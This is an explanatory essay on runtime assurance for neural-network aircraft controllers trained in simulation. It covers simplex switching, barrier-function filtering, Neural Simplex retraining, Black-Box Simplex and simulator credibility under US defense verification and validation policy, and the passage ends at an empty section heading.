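# Runtime assurance and the credibility required of simulators that train military autonomy

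## Training controllers in simulation, and what makes a simulator credible

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches an automated vehicle as it operates and overrides its controller before the vehicle breaks a stated safety limit. Military engineers are interested in it because some of the most capable aircraft controllers are now neural networks, and methods for verifying a neural network directly are still immature. Most of these networks are trained in simulators. Advocates of runtime assurance argue that, with a trustworthy monitor in place, the aircraft's safety no longer depends on how faithful the simulator was. To judge this argument, one needs to know what the simulator contributes and what people mean when they call a simulator credible.

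### Learning by simulated trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a scoring rule and a program searches for behavior that scores well. For a conventional autopilot, the engineer writes and tunes the control law directly. At each time step the learning program observes the aircraft's state, sends a command, and receives the next state and a reward or penalty. After each batch of experience it slightly adjusts its policy, the mapping from states to commands, which is usually a neural network. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, a paper led from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, wrote that training takes thousands to millions of simulated interactions. They were planning a flight test in which a network would bring a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman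 would stand in for an uncrewed aircraft but carry a safety pilot who could take over. The researchers wanted the network to learn, among other things, to close at less than 10 feet per second while the gap was between 300 and 100 feet.

Air combat has followed the same pattern. Teams built agents for one-on-one dogfights in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent that switches among several learned policies, each specialized for one part of an engagement. Both the training and the contest took place in simulation, using a model of the F-16's flight dynamics.

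Training a policy by trial and error in a real aircraft would be slow and, more importantly, would destroy aircraft. A million practice engagements of two minutes each would take about 33,000 flight hours, or nearly four years of continuous flying. Early in training, a policy issues nearly random commands, and it learns to avoid the ground and the other aircraft by hitting them. A simulator can reset after each collision. The same reasoning applies to missiles, which fly only once, and to any platform that must train against an opponent that shoots back.

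### The gap between simulation and reality

Training fits a policy to its simulator, including the simulator's errors. *Case Study* (2019), a verification of an autonomous racing car steered by a neural network, defines the gap between simulation and reality as the difference between a system's modeled and real performance. Every model has such a gap, but it is more dangerous for a learned controller than for a hand-designed one, because the search for reward tends to find behavior that works better in the model than in reality.

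For example, suppose a hypothetical fighter stalls at 125 knots in level flight. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of airspeed, so at 300 knots the aircraft can pull at most (300/125)², or 5.76, times its own weight, which gives a level turn of about 21 degrees per second. If the simulator overstates maximum lift by a fifth, the simulated aircraft can pull 6.9 times its weight and turn at about 25 degrees per second. The extra four degrees per second are a large advantage in a dogfight, so training will push the policy towards turns that would stall the real aircraft.

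Real simulator errors can have milder consequences. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a policy learned to intercept targets in a simulator that mixed up acceleration relative to a fixed frame with acceleration relative to the aircraft's own axes. The difference matters as soon as the aircraft banks. At 60 degrees of bank, an acceleration of 20 m/s² along the aircraft's vertical axis is 10 m/s² upwards and about 17 m/s² sideways relative to the ground. The team discovered the bug only after the policy had flown successfully in the real world. They kept the flawed policy so that their flight experiments would stay comparable, and accepted some loss of performance. The policy did slightly worse in the corrected simulator than it had before, but it still intercepted its targets in real flight.

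The team took this as a sign of robustness, which seems fair for this policy and this bug. But the flights succeeded before the bug was discovered and did not reveal that the simulator's physics was wrong, which is less reassuring about the credibility of simulators. A policy can work for reasons that have little to do with its simulator's accuracy, so a few good flights are weak evidence of how it will behave in conditions where the error matters more.

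Much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from effects that modelers deliberately leave out. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names time delays and noise as effects that idealized models usually neglect. The team addressed this with domain randomization, which varies uncertain quantities during training so that the policy encounters many slightly different aircraft. They added air drag to the model and varied its coefficients and the control delay, sampling one part of the delay between 4 and 36 milliseconds. Randomization helps to the extent that real conditions fall within the range of variations, but it doesn't protect against effects that nobody thought to vary.

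Another tactic is to have the policy give high-level commands, so that errors in the modeled dynamics matter less. The learned assistant in *From Novice to Skilled* (2023) commands a drone's velocity and leaves the motors to an ordinary flight controller. It transferred well from simulation to a user study with a real drone. In an outdoor demonstration without GPS, however, poor position estimates from the drone's sensors made the flight controller respond late. The drone stopped behaving like the model and the assistant's performance fell, even though the aerodynamics had not changed.

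*Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) treated the severity of the gap between simulation and reality as the central open question, and called tests against aerodynamic uncertainty essential before any real flight. Since then, several teams have moved policies for small drones straight from simulation to hardware. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real quadcopter caught a simulated target with no further training. The team also measured the gap by comparing the state the simulator predicted at each time step with the state recorded in the flight log. The drone flew in an indoor arena of 8 by 8 by 5 meters, where a motion-capture system reported its position 200 times a second. Results like this show that the gap can be small where engineers control the conditions,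 but they provide little evidence about its size for a fast jet in weather, and even less for one under fire.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

*DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Instruction 5000.61, 2024) is the current US Department of Defense policy for deciding when to trust a simulation. Verification means checking whether the simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation means determining how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

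The interceptor's bug would be a verification failure if the programmers had written down the right equations but coded them wrongly. The invented fighter's excess lift is a validation failure, because the specification is wrong about the wing even if the code follows it exactly. Accreditation is a decision by a responsible person or organization, based on the evidence from verification and validation and on how much inaccuracy is acceptable for the simulator's purpose.

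The instruction defines a "specific intended use" as a detailed statement that covers the class of problem the user wants to address (such as a decision to field a system), how the user will apply the simulation, and what kind of output matters. Under this definition, a simulator can be valid only for a particular use. One that predicts fuel burn well enough to plan sorties may be worthless for studying spins, and its accreditation for the first purpose does not cover the second. Credibility here means justified confidence that a simulation is accurate enough for one stated use.

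The rule is stricter where simulation replaces live trials. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for the testers who judge whether a system works in realistic conditions, prohibits accrediting a simulation until it has been verified and validated for the intended evaluation and the intended region of the operational envelope. Testers may use simulation where live trials are impractical, such as when they would be too large or dangerous or no real enemy system is available, but they must use live data to quantify their confidence in the results. The manual covers simulations that supply results for the record in place of live data. A simulator used only to train a policy appears to fall outside it, although Instruction 5000.61 still applies to any model that supports the department's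 products.

### Three claims that a simulator may have to support

For a learned controller, the simulator's stated use can be any of three different claims, and much confusion about credibility comes from failing to distinguish them.

The least demanding standard is that the controller learned something useful. The simulator has to be good enough for training to produce the intended skill, and a modest number of flights can check whether it did. The interceptor met this standard even though its simulator had faulty physics. A poor simulator usually leads to a disappointing controller and another round of training.

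Calling a controller safe to fly is a claim about everything it might do, including in the worst case, and an average score is almost no evidence for that claim. A policy that wins 99 of 100 simulated fights and flies into the ground in the other earns a high average reward but is too dangerous to fly. To support a safety claim, a simulator must be accurate in the rare, extreme states where accidents happen, which are usually the states with the least flight data.

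To support the claim that the controller will perform in combat, the simulator must also represent enemy aircraft, sensors, jamming and tactics, and flight tests at home can check only some of this. The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 modified so that an AI agent can fly it, and it has flown in DARPA's air combat program. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even VISTA lacks real-world sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries. Instruction 5000.61 makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final validation authority for simulated foreign forces, so part of the evidence for the combat claim is intelligence about other countries' weapons, with whatever uncertainty that intelligence has.

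Evidence for one claim about a controller, such as that it is safe, needs a further argument before it can support another, such as that it is militarily useful. A controller that flies gentle circles at high altitude may be safe but have no military use. One that would beat any enemy pilot may do so by cutting across its own wingman's path.

### Why live testing cannot settle the matter

Hobbs and colleagues reject the option of flying the real aircraft until doubts about the simulator are resolved, arguing that traditional verification of an autonomous control system "may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing". *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper with several of the same authors, repeats the figure without the "may" and attributes it to a 2016 study of self-driving cars from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

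That study, by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, counts miles and not hours. Its starting point is the rate at which people die on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a vehicle has reliability R per mile, meaning the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, then the number of failure-free miles n needed to demonstrate that reliability with confidence C is

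n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C at 95 percent and R at 99.9999989 percent, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 11 billion miles to show that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If the cars were only 5 percent safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

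The "hundreds of billions" figure applies when a tester wants to detect a very small improvement over a very low death rate. At the study's speed of 25 miles per hour, driving 215 billion miles takes 8.6 billion hours, and the 275 million miles needed for the basic demonstration take 11 million hours. The figure in the Air Force papers is therefore too high by a factor of at least 25. Road deaths may also be the wrong benchmark for a military aircraft.

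A better estimate starts from the failure rate the aircraft has to meet. For rare failures, the formula reduces to about three divided by the target rate per hour, which gives the failure-free hours required for 95 percent confidence. Showing fewer than one loss per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours, and a target of one per billion hours takes about three billion. A hundred billion failure-free hours would make sense only for a target of about one failure in 33 billion hours.

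The conclusion still holds with the corrected numbers. Three hundred thousand hours is far more than a test program for a new aircraft can fly, and the calculation rests on generous assumptions. It treats every hour as an equal and independent sample of the conditions in which the aircraft will serve, but flights on peacetime test ranges do not sample wartime conditions. It also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers often retrain learned controllers, and strictly the count of hours restarts each time. Hours flown in familiar conditions also do not carry over easily to unfamiliar ones, because black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

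The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out anything known beforehand from analysis of the control law, component tests, or simulation. Kalra and Paddock themselves conclude that developers need other methods, including virtual testing, to supplement driving. But a tester who replaces flight hours with simulated hours has to show that the simulator is accurate in the rare states that matter for safety, which is the hardest thing to show about it. Hobbs and colleagues instead leave the network unverified and place a much simpler component, which engineers can verify, between the network and the aircraft.

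## How runtime assurance overrides an unverified controller

The idea of placing a simple guard around a controller that nobody can verify predates learned controllers. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and several co-workers wanted a safe way to install new control software in a running system, given that the new software would contain bugs. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1996) was written with commercial components in mind, which keep a system affordable but tie its owner to the vendor's upgrades. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, including Sha, 1998) applied the method to plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

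### Two controllers, a monitor and a switch

The simplex architecture runs two controllers side by side. The primary controller is the capable one. It may be new, complicated or learned, and nobody has verified it. The backup controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the vehicle safe from a known set of states. At every control step, the system does the following:

1. Sensors report the vehicle's state.
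2. The primary controller proposes a command, and the backup controller computes its own.
3. The monitor predicts the state the vehicle would reach if it carried out the primary controller's command for one step.
4. If the backup could still recover from that state, a switch passes the primary controller's command to the vehicle. Otherwise it passes the backup's command.

The monitor allows any command, even a clumsy maneuver, as long as the backup could recover the aircraft afterwards. Because it doesn't evaluate the quality of commands, it can be much simpler than the controller it monitors.

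According to Foo's lecture slides on Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, splitting a development budget among diverse versions of a component can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. A simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions matters more. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, describes this architecture as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

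The primary controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, opens with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

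### Why the monitor cannot wait for the limit

An aircraft has momentum, so a monitor that waits until the aircraft reaches a safety limit will act too late. Suppose an aircraft must not go below a certain altitude, the floor, and is descending at 100 m/s. The backup controller pulls up with a net upward acceleration of 30 m/s², which requires about 4 g of lift because gravity cancels 1 g. The pull takes effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor intervenes.

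The aircraft descends 100 × 0.5 = 50 m during the delay. The pull then takes another 3.3 seconds and 100²/(2 × 30) = 167 m to stop the descent. The full recovery uses 217 m, so the monitor must act while the aircraft is at least that far above the floor.

A monitor that acts even a little late can let the aircraft go through the floor. If it waits until the aircraft is 100 m above the floor, the aircraft drops 50 m during the delay before the pull begins, and it crosses the floor still descending at 84 m/s. If the monitor waits until the aircraft reaches the floor, the aircraft sinks 217 m below it.

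For any descent rate v in meters per second, the height needed is

0.5v + v²/60.

The recoverable set consists of all the states from which the backup controller can still keep every safety limit. In this example, an aircraft descending at v m/s is in the set if its height above the floor is at least 0.5v + v²/60 metres, which is 67 m at 50 m/s and 767 m at 200 m/s. An aircraft 150 m above the floor and descending at 100 m/s has not yet broken a limit, but it is outside the recoverable set, so this backup cannot keep it above the floor.

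The set depends on the backup as well as the aircraft. A backup that pulled up at a net 40 m/s² would need only 175 m to recover from the same dive. The set also depends on the numbers used to describe the vehicle, so the 217 m figure is no more reliable than the 30 m/s² used to calculate it.

A real monitor has to act slightly earlier. If it checks ten times a second, the aircraft loses 10 m between checks, so the monitor has to test the state the aircraft would reach by the next check, which moves the trigger up to 227 m. The calculation also assumed a steady descent during the delay. If the primary controller was pushing the nose down when the monitor intervened, and the aircraft kept accelerating downwards at 10 m/s² for the half-second delay, the recovery would need 235 m. Designers therefore make the safety envelope smaller than the recoverable set and call the difference a buffer.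 The safety envelope is the set of states and commands within which the monitor lets the primary controller act.

Too large a buffer causes nuisance interventions, which override the primary controller when it was not about to break a limit. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots dived at the ground from many angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their timing, the developers derived the criterion that pilots will not regard an intervention as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the system could still save the aircraft. In the floor example, 1.5 seconds of descent is 150 m, so by this criterion a monitor that intervenes between 217 m and 367 m is neither too late nor too early.

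### Finding the edge of the recoverable set

The floor example has a formula for the edge because the vehicle has only two state variables, height and descent rate. In their survey, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of building a monitor for more complicated vehicles.

An explicit monitor uses a region that engineers compute in advance, so in flight it only checks whether the predicted state lies inside, which takes little computing. But the methods for computing such regions scale poorly to vehicles with many state variables, and they often yield a region much smaller than the true recoverable set, so the monitor intervenes more often than it needs to.

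An implicit monitor checks safety by simulation instead of storing a map of the safe region. At each step, it simulates the backup controller's recovery from the predicted next state. It checks that every point on the simulated path respects the limits and that the path ends in a backup set, a small collection of states that engineers know to be safe indefinitely. For a car, the backup set might be standing still in a safe place, and for a fixed-wing aircraft it might be a loiter circle. Auto GCAS works this way, predicting the path of its own pull-up and intervening when that path, with a buffer, meets the stored terrain.

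The implicit method runs a simulation on board the aircraft. This simulation is less demanding than the training simulator because it only has to predict one fixed maneuver for a short time and need not represent the mission. Its predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach. It also checks the path only at sampled points, so it can miss a brief violation between samples unless the designer tightens the limits or uses smaller steps.

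The safety theorem for the switching form assumes that no state in the recoverable set breaks a limit, and that the backup controller, started anywhere in the set, keeps the vehicle in it. If the vehicle starts in the set, and the monitor passes a command only when the next state is also in the set, then the vehicle never leaves it and so never breaks a limit. This is because at every step either the monitor has checked the primary controller's command or the backup is flying, and in both cases the next state is in the set.

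The theorem assumes that engineers have verified the backup over the whole set, that the monitor knows the vehicle's full state, that the monitor's model correctly predicts the next state, and that the check finishes before the command goes out. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the vehicle's dynamics, and the original design may then not work. The theorem assumes nothing about the primary controller, which could issue random commands without affecting the proof.

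### Handing control back

After an intervention, the monitor needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the triggering condition ends. A latched system keeps the backup in charge until it meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular flight condition, or a human operator's decision. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the original simplex work, the primary controller stayed disabled until someone manually re-enabled it. Auto GCAS latches only briefly, holding its maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

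An unlatched switch can chatter, passing control rapidly back and forth between the primary controller and the backup, which wears out actuators and makes for a rough ride. In the floor example, once the pull has begun, the aircraft's margin inside the recoverable set grows at 15 m/s, because the distance the formula allows for the half-second delay shrinks as the descent slows. After a tenth of a second the margin is 1.5 m and the aircraft is still descending at 97 m/s. If the monitor returns control at this point and the primary controller resumes a steady dive, the margin is gone in about 15 milliseconds and the backup has to step in again.

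The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. Phan and colleagues give the example of a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s that brakes at 1.6 m/s². At full speed, the backup takes over when an obstacle would come within 0.41 m: 0.2 m for braking, 0.2 m of required clearance, and 0.01 m for blind spots between sensors. The primary controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The rover can cover the extra 0.4 m in five control steps, so at least four steps must pass before the backup could need to take over again.

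Their alternative is to simulate the primary controller for a number of steps and return control only if it would not trigger the monitor during those steps. Neither rule affects the safety theorem, provided that control never returns to the primary controller while the takeover condition still holds. The choice of rule does determine how much of the mission the primary controller flies. A backup that can only pull up and level off can't complete an intercept, so if the monitor latches permanently, a combat aircraft's mission ends at the first intervention.

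### Filtering instead of switching

A switch replaces the whole command, even if a small correction would have been enough. The alternative is to pass on the safe command that is closest to the one the primary controller wanted. Engineers call this active set invariance filtering. It applies to vehicles whose motion has the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the command. The term f(x) describes how the state changes under a zero command, and g(x) describes how strongly the command affects it. At each step the filter solves this problem:

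u_act = the u in U that minimizes ‖u − u_des‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Here, u_des is the command the primary controller outputs, u_act is the command the vehicle receives, and U is the set of commands the actuators can carry out. The double bars denote the distance between two commands. Each BC_i is the barrier condition for one of the N safety constraints. If u_des already satisfies them all, it is the closest safe command, and the filter leaves it unchanged.

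To write a barrier condition, the engineer first needs a function h(x) that is positive inside the safety envelope, zero on its edge and negative outside. The condition is

BC(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

L_f h(x) is the rate at which h would change under a zero command, and L_g h(x) u is the amount the command adds to that rate, so their sum is the rate of change of h. The function α is strictly increasing and equals zero when h is zero. At the edge of the envelope, the condition therefore requires that h not decrease, which keeps the vehicle from leaving. Deeper inside, α(h) is positive, and the condition allows h to fall, but only at a limited rate.

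The floor example shows how this works, if we leave out the delay to keep the algebra short. Let z be the height above the floor, v the descent rate, and u the net upward acceleration, which can be at most 30 m/s². The recovery needs v²/60 meters, so h = z − v²/60. The rate of change of h is −v + (v/30)u, where the first term is L_f h and v/30 is L_g h. Choosing α(h) = h, in units of one per second, gives the barrier condition

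u ≥ 30(1 − h/v).

At 100 m/s and 400 m above the floor, this allows any command down to a downward acceleration of 40 m/s², so the primary controller is in practice unrestricted. At 267 m the minimum allowed acceleration is zero, so the dive may continue but not steepen. An aircraft still descending at 100 m/s would have to pull up at 20 m/s² or more at 200 m, and at the full 30 m/s² at 167 m. A switch would have left the primary controller alone until 167 m and then applied the maximum pull at once.

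The choice of α determines how early and how gently the filter acts. With α(h) = h/4, the filter would begin to resist a steady 100 m/s dive at 567 m. The intervention is gentler, but the filter also interferes with much flying that was never dangerous.

The basic filter needs an h that accounts for the vehicle's momentum, which is why h includes the stopping distance. If h were just z, the height above the floor, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the command u. L_g h would then be zero, and no choice of u would affect the condition. Extensions of the method handle such cases.

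The filter's theorem requires a vehicle model of the stated form, with f and g smooth enough that each starting state and command history leads to a single future. It also requires that h have a continuous, nonzero slope at the edge of the envelope and that the vehicle start inside. Most importantly, every state in the envelope must have at least one command in U that satisfies the barrier conditions. The survey's formula for this last requirement tests each condition separately, which is enough when there is only one. When there are several, the same command must satisfy them all. For example, staying above an altitude floor may require a pull-up that another aircraft just above rules out, even though either condition is easy to meet alone.

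The theorem also assumes continuous time, but a flight computer holds each command until its next update, so a practical design needs some margin for the interval between updates. In theory, a filter with an explicit envelope needs no backup controller, but the survey recommends one in case no command satisfies the conditions or a disturbance pushes the vehicle outside the envelope.

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering on a simulated vehicle that accelerated straight at a wall and updated its commands ten times a second. They tested an explicit version of each, which used a precomputed safe region, and an implicit version, which used an on-board simulation. The explicit and implicit versions behaved almost identically, though both can find the edge of the safe region almost exactly for such a simple vehicle. The filters stayed slightly further from the limit than the switching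 versions because of the α term.

The Air Force researchers were planning a formation flight that was meant to be the first test of a filtering system on a full-scale aircraft. The filter would handle collision avoidance and a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross. Hobbs and colleagues describe the test aircraft's own safety trips as a second, switching layer around the filter. If the aircraft left a restricted part of its flight envelope, the trips would shut off both the network and its filter and restore the aircraft's normal handling for the safety pilot.

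### Neural Simplex: correcting the primary controller

A standard simplex system does not update the primary controller after an intervention, so a controller that makes a mistake in one situation will repeat it whenever that situation recurs. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues adds a module that retrains the primary controller's neural network while the backup is in control.

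During an intervention, the network keeps running in shadow mode and outputs commands that the vehicle does not carry out. The module simulates each command for a single time step to see where it would have led, then assigns a reward. Commands that would have taken the vehicle out of the recoverable set receive a large penalty. Retraining uses the network's own rejected commands rather than the backup's replacements.

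Phan and colleagues tested the method on the simulated rover, which had to reach a target while avoiding 12 obstacles. The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting positions. The backup controlled the rover for 70,974 time steps, each producing one update to the network. They then compared the original and retrained networks by running both without the monitor from the same 1,000 starting positions.

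| | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would have triggered the monitor | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Runs that timed out | 35 | 22 |

The improvement was not steady. After 20,000 updates the average reward was slightly lower than at the start, although the network was already triggering the monitor less often. Three million more samples of the original training helped less than the 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations where the network had gone wrong. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table shows improvement only on a familiar course.

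In a second study, of a simulated artificial pancreas, the researchers deliberately undertrained the network that doses insulin. The backup could only switch off the pump, since the system cannot remove insulin once the patient has received it. The network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after 61 updates.

The safety theorem is the same as for ordinary simplex, with the added condition that the monitor never returns control to the network while its takeover condition holds. The proof does not depend on retraining, so a retraining run that made the network worse would reduce performance but not safety. Phan and colleagues explicitly assume that the controllers can observe the full state. When sensors show only part of it, the system has to reconstruct the rest from past states and actions, a process they call error-prone.

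Strictly speaking, retraining a controller restarts its count of flight hours. Under simplex, however, engineers can change the primary controller as often as they like without repeating the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on that controller. After each change, they still have to gather new evidence that the controller performs its mission well.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the backup in flight

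Ordinary simplex requires engineers to verify the backup controller in advance. This can be hard for a nonlinear vehicle, and it excludes some of the best recovery methods, including neural networks. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement by checking the backup's plan each time the system proposes one. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machines.)

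The monitor always stores one plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step, the primary controller proposes a command, and the backup builds a new plan that starts with that command and continues with a recovery. The monitor simulates the new plan to check that it is permanently safe, meaning that the vehicle stays within every limit during the plan and for as long as it repeats the last command afterward. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one, and the vehicle carries out the primary controller's command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan, and the vehicle carries out the next step of that plan's recovery.

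Mehmood and colleagues proved two theorems about this design. The safety theorem assumes that the system starts with a permanently safe plan and that the monitor accepts only plans that are permanently safe under every disturbance the model allows. The theorem holds however bad the two controllers are. At every step the stored plan is either the remainder of a safe plan or a new safe plan, so the vehicle always has a safe plan to follow.

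A monitor that rejected every plan would also satisfy the safety theorem. The transparency theorem therefore gives three conditions under which the primary controller keeps full control: each of its commands must leave some permanently safe plan available, the backup must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every permanently safe plan. If the backup misses safe plans, the vehicle stays safe but the monitor overrides the primary controller more often than necessary.

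The main case study used simulated F-16s, each with 16 state variables. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle at an altitude of 1,000 feet, flying towards the center at 807 feet per second. The primary controller sent each one straight to a point beyond the opposite side, which would have made them all collide in the middle. The aircraft received new commands every two seconds. The backup controller was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, which recommends left or right turns.

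There were good reasons to distrust this backup. Its designers had compressed a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes into the networks, with some loss, and had analyzed the system mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The system also assumed that an aircraft starts turning as soon as it receives the advice, but an F-16 has to roll first.

The monitor accepted a plan only if no aircraft stalled or otherwise exceeded the model's limits, every pair stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, and the plan ended with all aircraft nearly level and moving away from one another for several seconds. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as a horizontal separation under 500 feet. The first stored plan was for the aircraft to fly in clockwise circles indefinitely.

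| Aircraft | Diameter of starting circle (feet) | Closest approach with the networks alone (feet) | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 70,000 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | 90,000 | Collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but pushed the aircraft far off their routes. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly much straighter and pass closer together, because the monitor intervened only to protect the 1,500-foot separation. With 15 aircraft, they formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

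The margin of half a foot in the last case was possible only because the monitor predicted each aircraft's path with the same model that simulated the aircraft, so the study did not test how the method copes with an inaccurate model. In a separate study of seven simulated robots with disturbances to their motion, the team measured how long the computation takes when it allows for uncertainty. Calculating every position the robots might reach took about two milliseconds, but the robots' equations were linear and far simpler than an F-16's. The F-16 study also did not include an intruder that ignored the plan, because the monitor checked the plans of all the aircraft together.

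Computing time would limit the method on a real aircraft. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between commands, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code and parallel processors would extend this. When an answer is late, the monitor falls back on the stored plan, so the delay is not dangerous in itself. But if the monitor is regularly late, the aircraft will fly old recovery plans instead of its mission.

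## The argument that assurance moves from the simulator to the envelope

The safety theorems for simplex and its variants assume nothing about the primary controller, so they hold regardless of any errors it learned from its training simulator. Advocates of runtime assurance conclude that engineers can put their effort into justifying the safety envelope instead of the simulator.

### The four premises

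The theorems describe mathematical vehicles. To carry their result over to a real aircraft, the argument needs four premises:

1. Engineers can write the hazards that matter as limits on states the aircraft can measure.
2. Engineers computed the recoverable set from a bounding model, a vehicle model that need not be accurate, provided the real vehicle never does worse than it predicts.
3. The monitor sees the true state, acts in time, and does not fail together with the primary controller.
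4. The monitor and backup fail rarely enough, however often the primary controller calls on them.

The conclusion is that the safety claim holds whatever the controller learned, so the training simulator needs no credibility for that claim.

In the floor example, the hazard is hitting the ground, which engineers can write as a minimum altitude. Attacking the wrong target would be much harder to write as a limit. The bounding model must not overestimate how well the real aircraft can pull up. A model that assumes a net 25 m/s² for an aircraft that manages 30 is inaccurate, but the error only raises the trigger from 217 m to 250 m, and the aircraft stops descending well above the floor. The monitor needs the true height and descent rate, and a fault that upsets the primary controller, such as a bad sensor feeding both, must not also corrupt the monitor's readings.

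Premise 4 is there because real monitors and actuators sometimes fail, which the theorems don't account for. A demand occurs whenever the primary controller would leave the safety envelope without intervention. Each demand gives the protection another chance to fail, and a badly trained controller may produce a great many demands, so "however often" is a strong condition.

If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it covers only safety. A controller that learned nothing would also be safe behind this monitor, though the aircraft would repeatedly have to pull up from the floor. Showing that the controller is useful and will perform in combat still requires separate evidence.

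The argument also assumes that the training simulator can affect the aircraft only through the controller. But engineers may be tempted to reuse the simulator's aerodynamic data to compute the recoverable set. A monitor built on the invented fighter's overstated lift, for example, would allow the same stalling turns that training had encouraged.

### How much the argument lets engineers drop

Some advocates state the conclusion more strongly than others. The strongest version is that the safety claim does not require a credible simulator. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 slide deck from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, takes this position. It states that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture ensures they do not affect system safety.

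Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, likewise write that engineers can design runtime assurance completely independently of the primary controller, which separates the safety of a mission from its success. Their tests show that this independence is not enough to make a design safe. They simulated several spacecraft inspecting another object in many randomly varied scenarios. They found no scenario in which centralized runtime assurance failed to assure safety, but found some in which a decentralized version did, and proposed ways to mitigate those failures.

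A more cautious position is that the simulator needs less credibility than before. Suppose a program has to show fewer than one loss per 100,000 hours, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours if nothing guards the controller. Now suppose a perfect monitor covers the hazards behind nine in ten of the losses the controller would otherwise cause. The controller's own loss rate can then be ten times higher and the system will still meet the target. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes about 30,000 hours in which the controller neither loses the aircraft nor needs the monitor to prevent a loss. The monitor therefore cuts the evidence required about the controller, from a simulator or any other source, by a factor of ten. The nine-in-ten figure also needs evidence, which may well come from a simulator.

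One could also argue that credibility is still necessary, but for the bounding model rather than the training simulator. The bounding model has to be accurate, or err on the safe side, only for the few maneuvers the backup flies, while a training simulator has to be accurate about anything the policy might learn to exploit. The bounding model should usually be easier to justify, since engineers can fly the pull-up on a test range and measure it. But the measurements have to reach the edges of the envelope, because the backup will have to work there.

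These positions are compatible. A training simulator might need no credibility to support a safety claim about the ground, but some to support a claim about a hazard the envelope leaves out. Neither would reduce the credibility that the model behind the envelope needs. Disagreement tends to arise when someone says the training simulator needs no credibility and a listener takes that to cover every simulation in the program.

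### The Air Force program with Barron Associates

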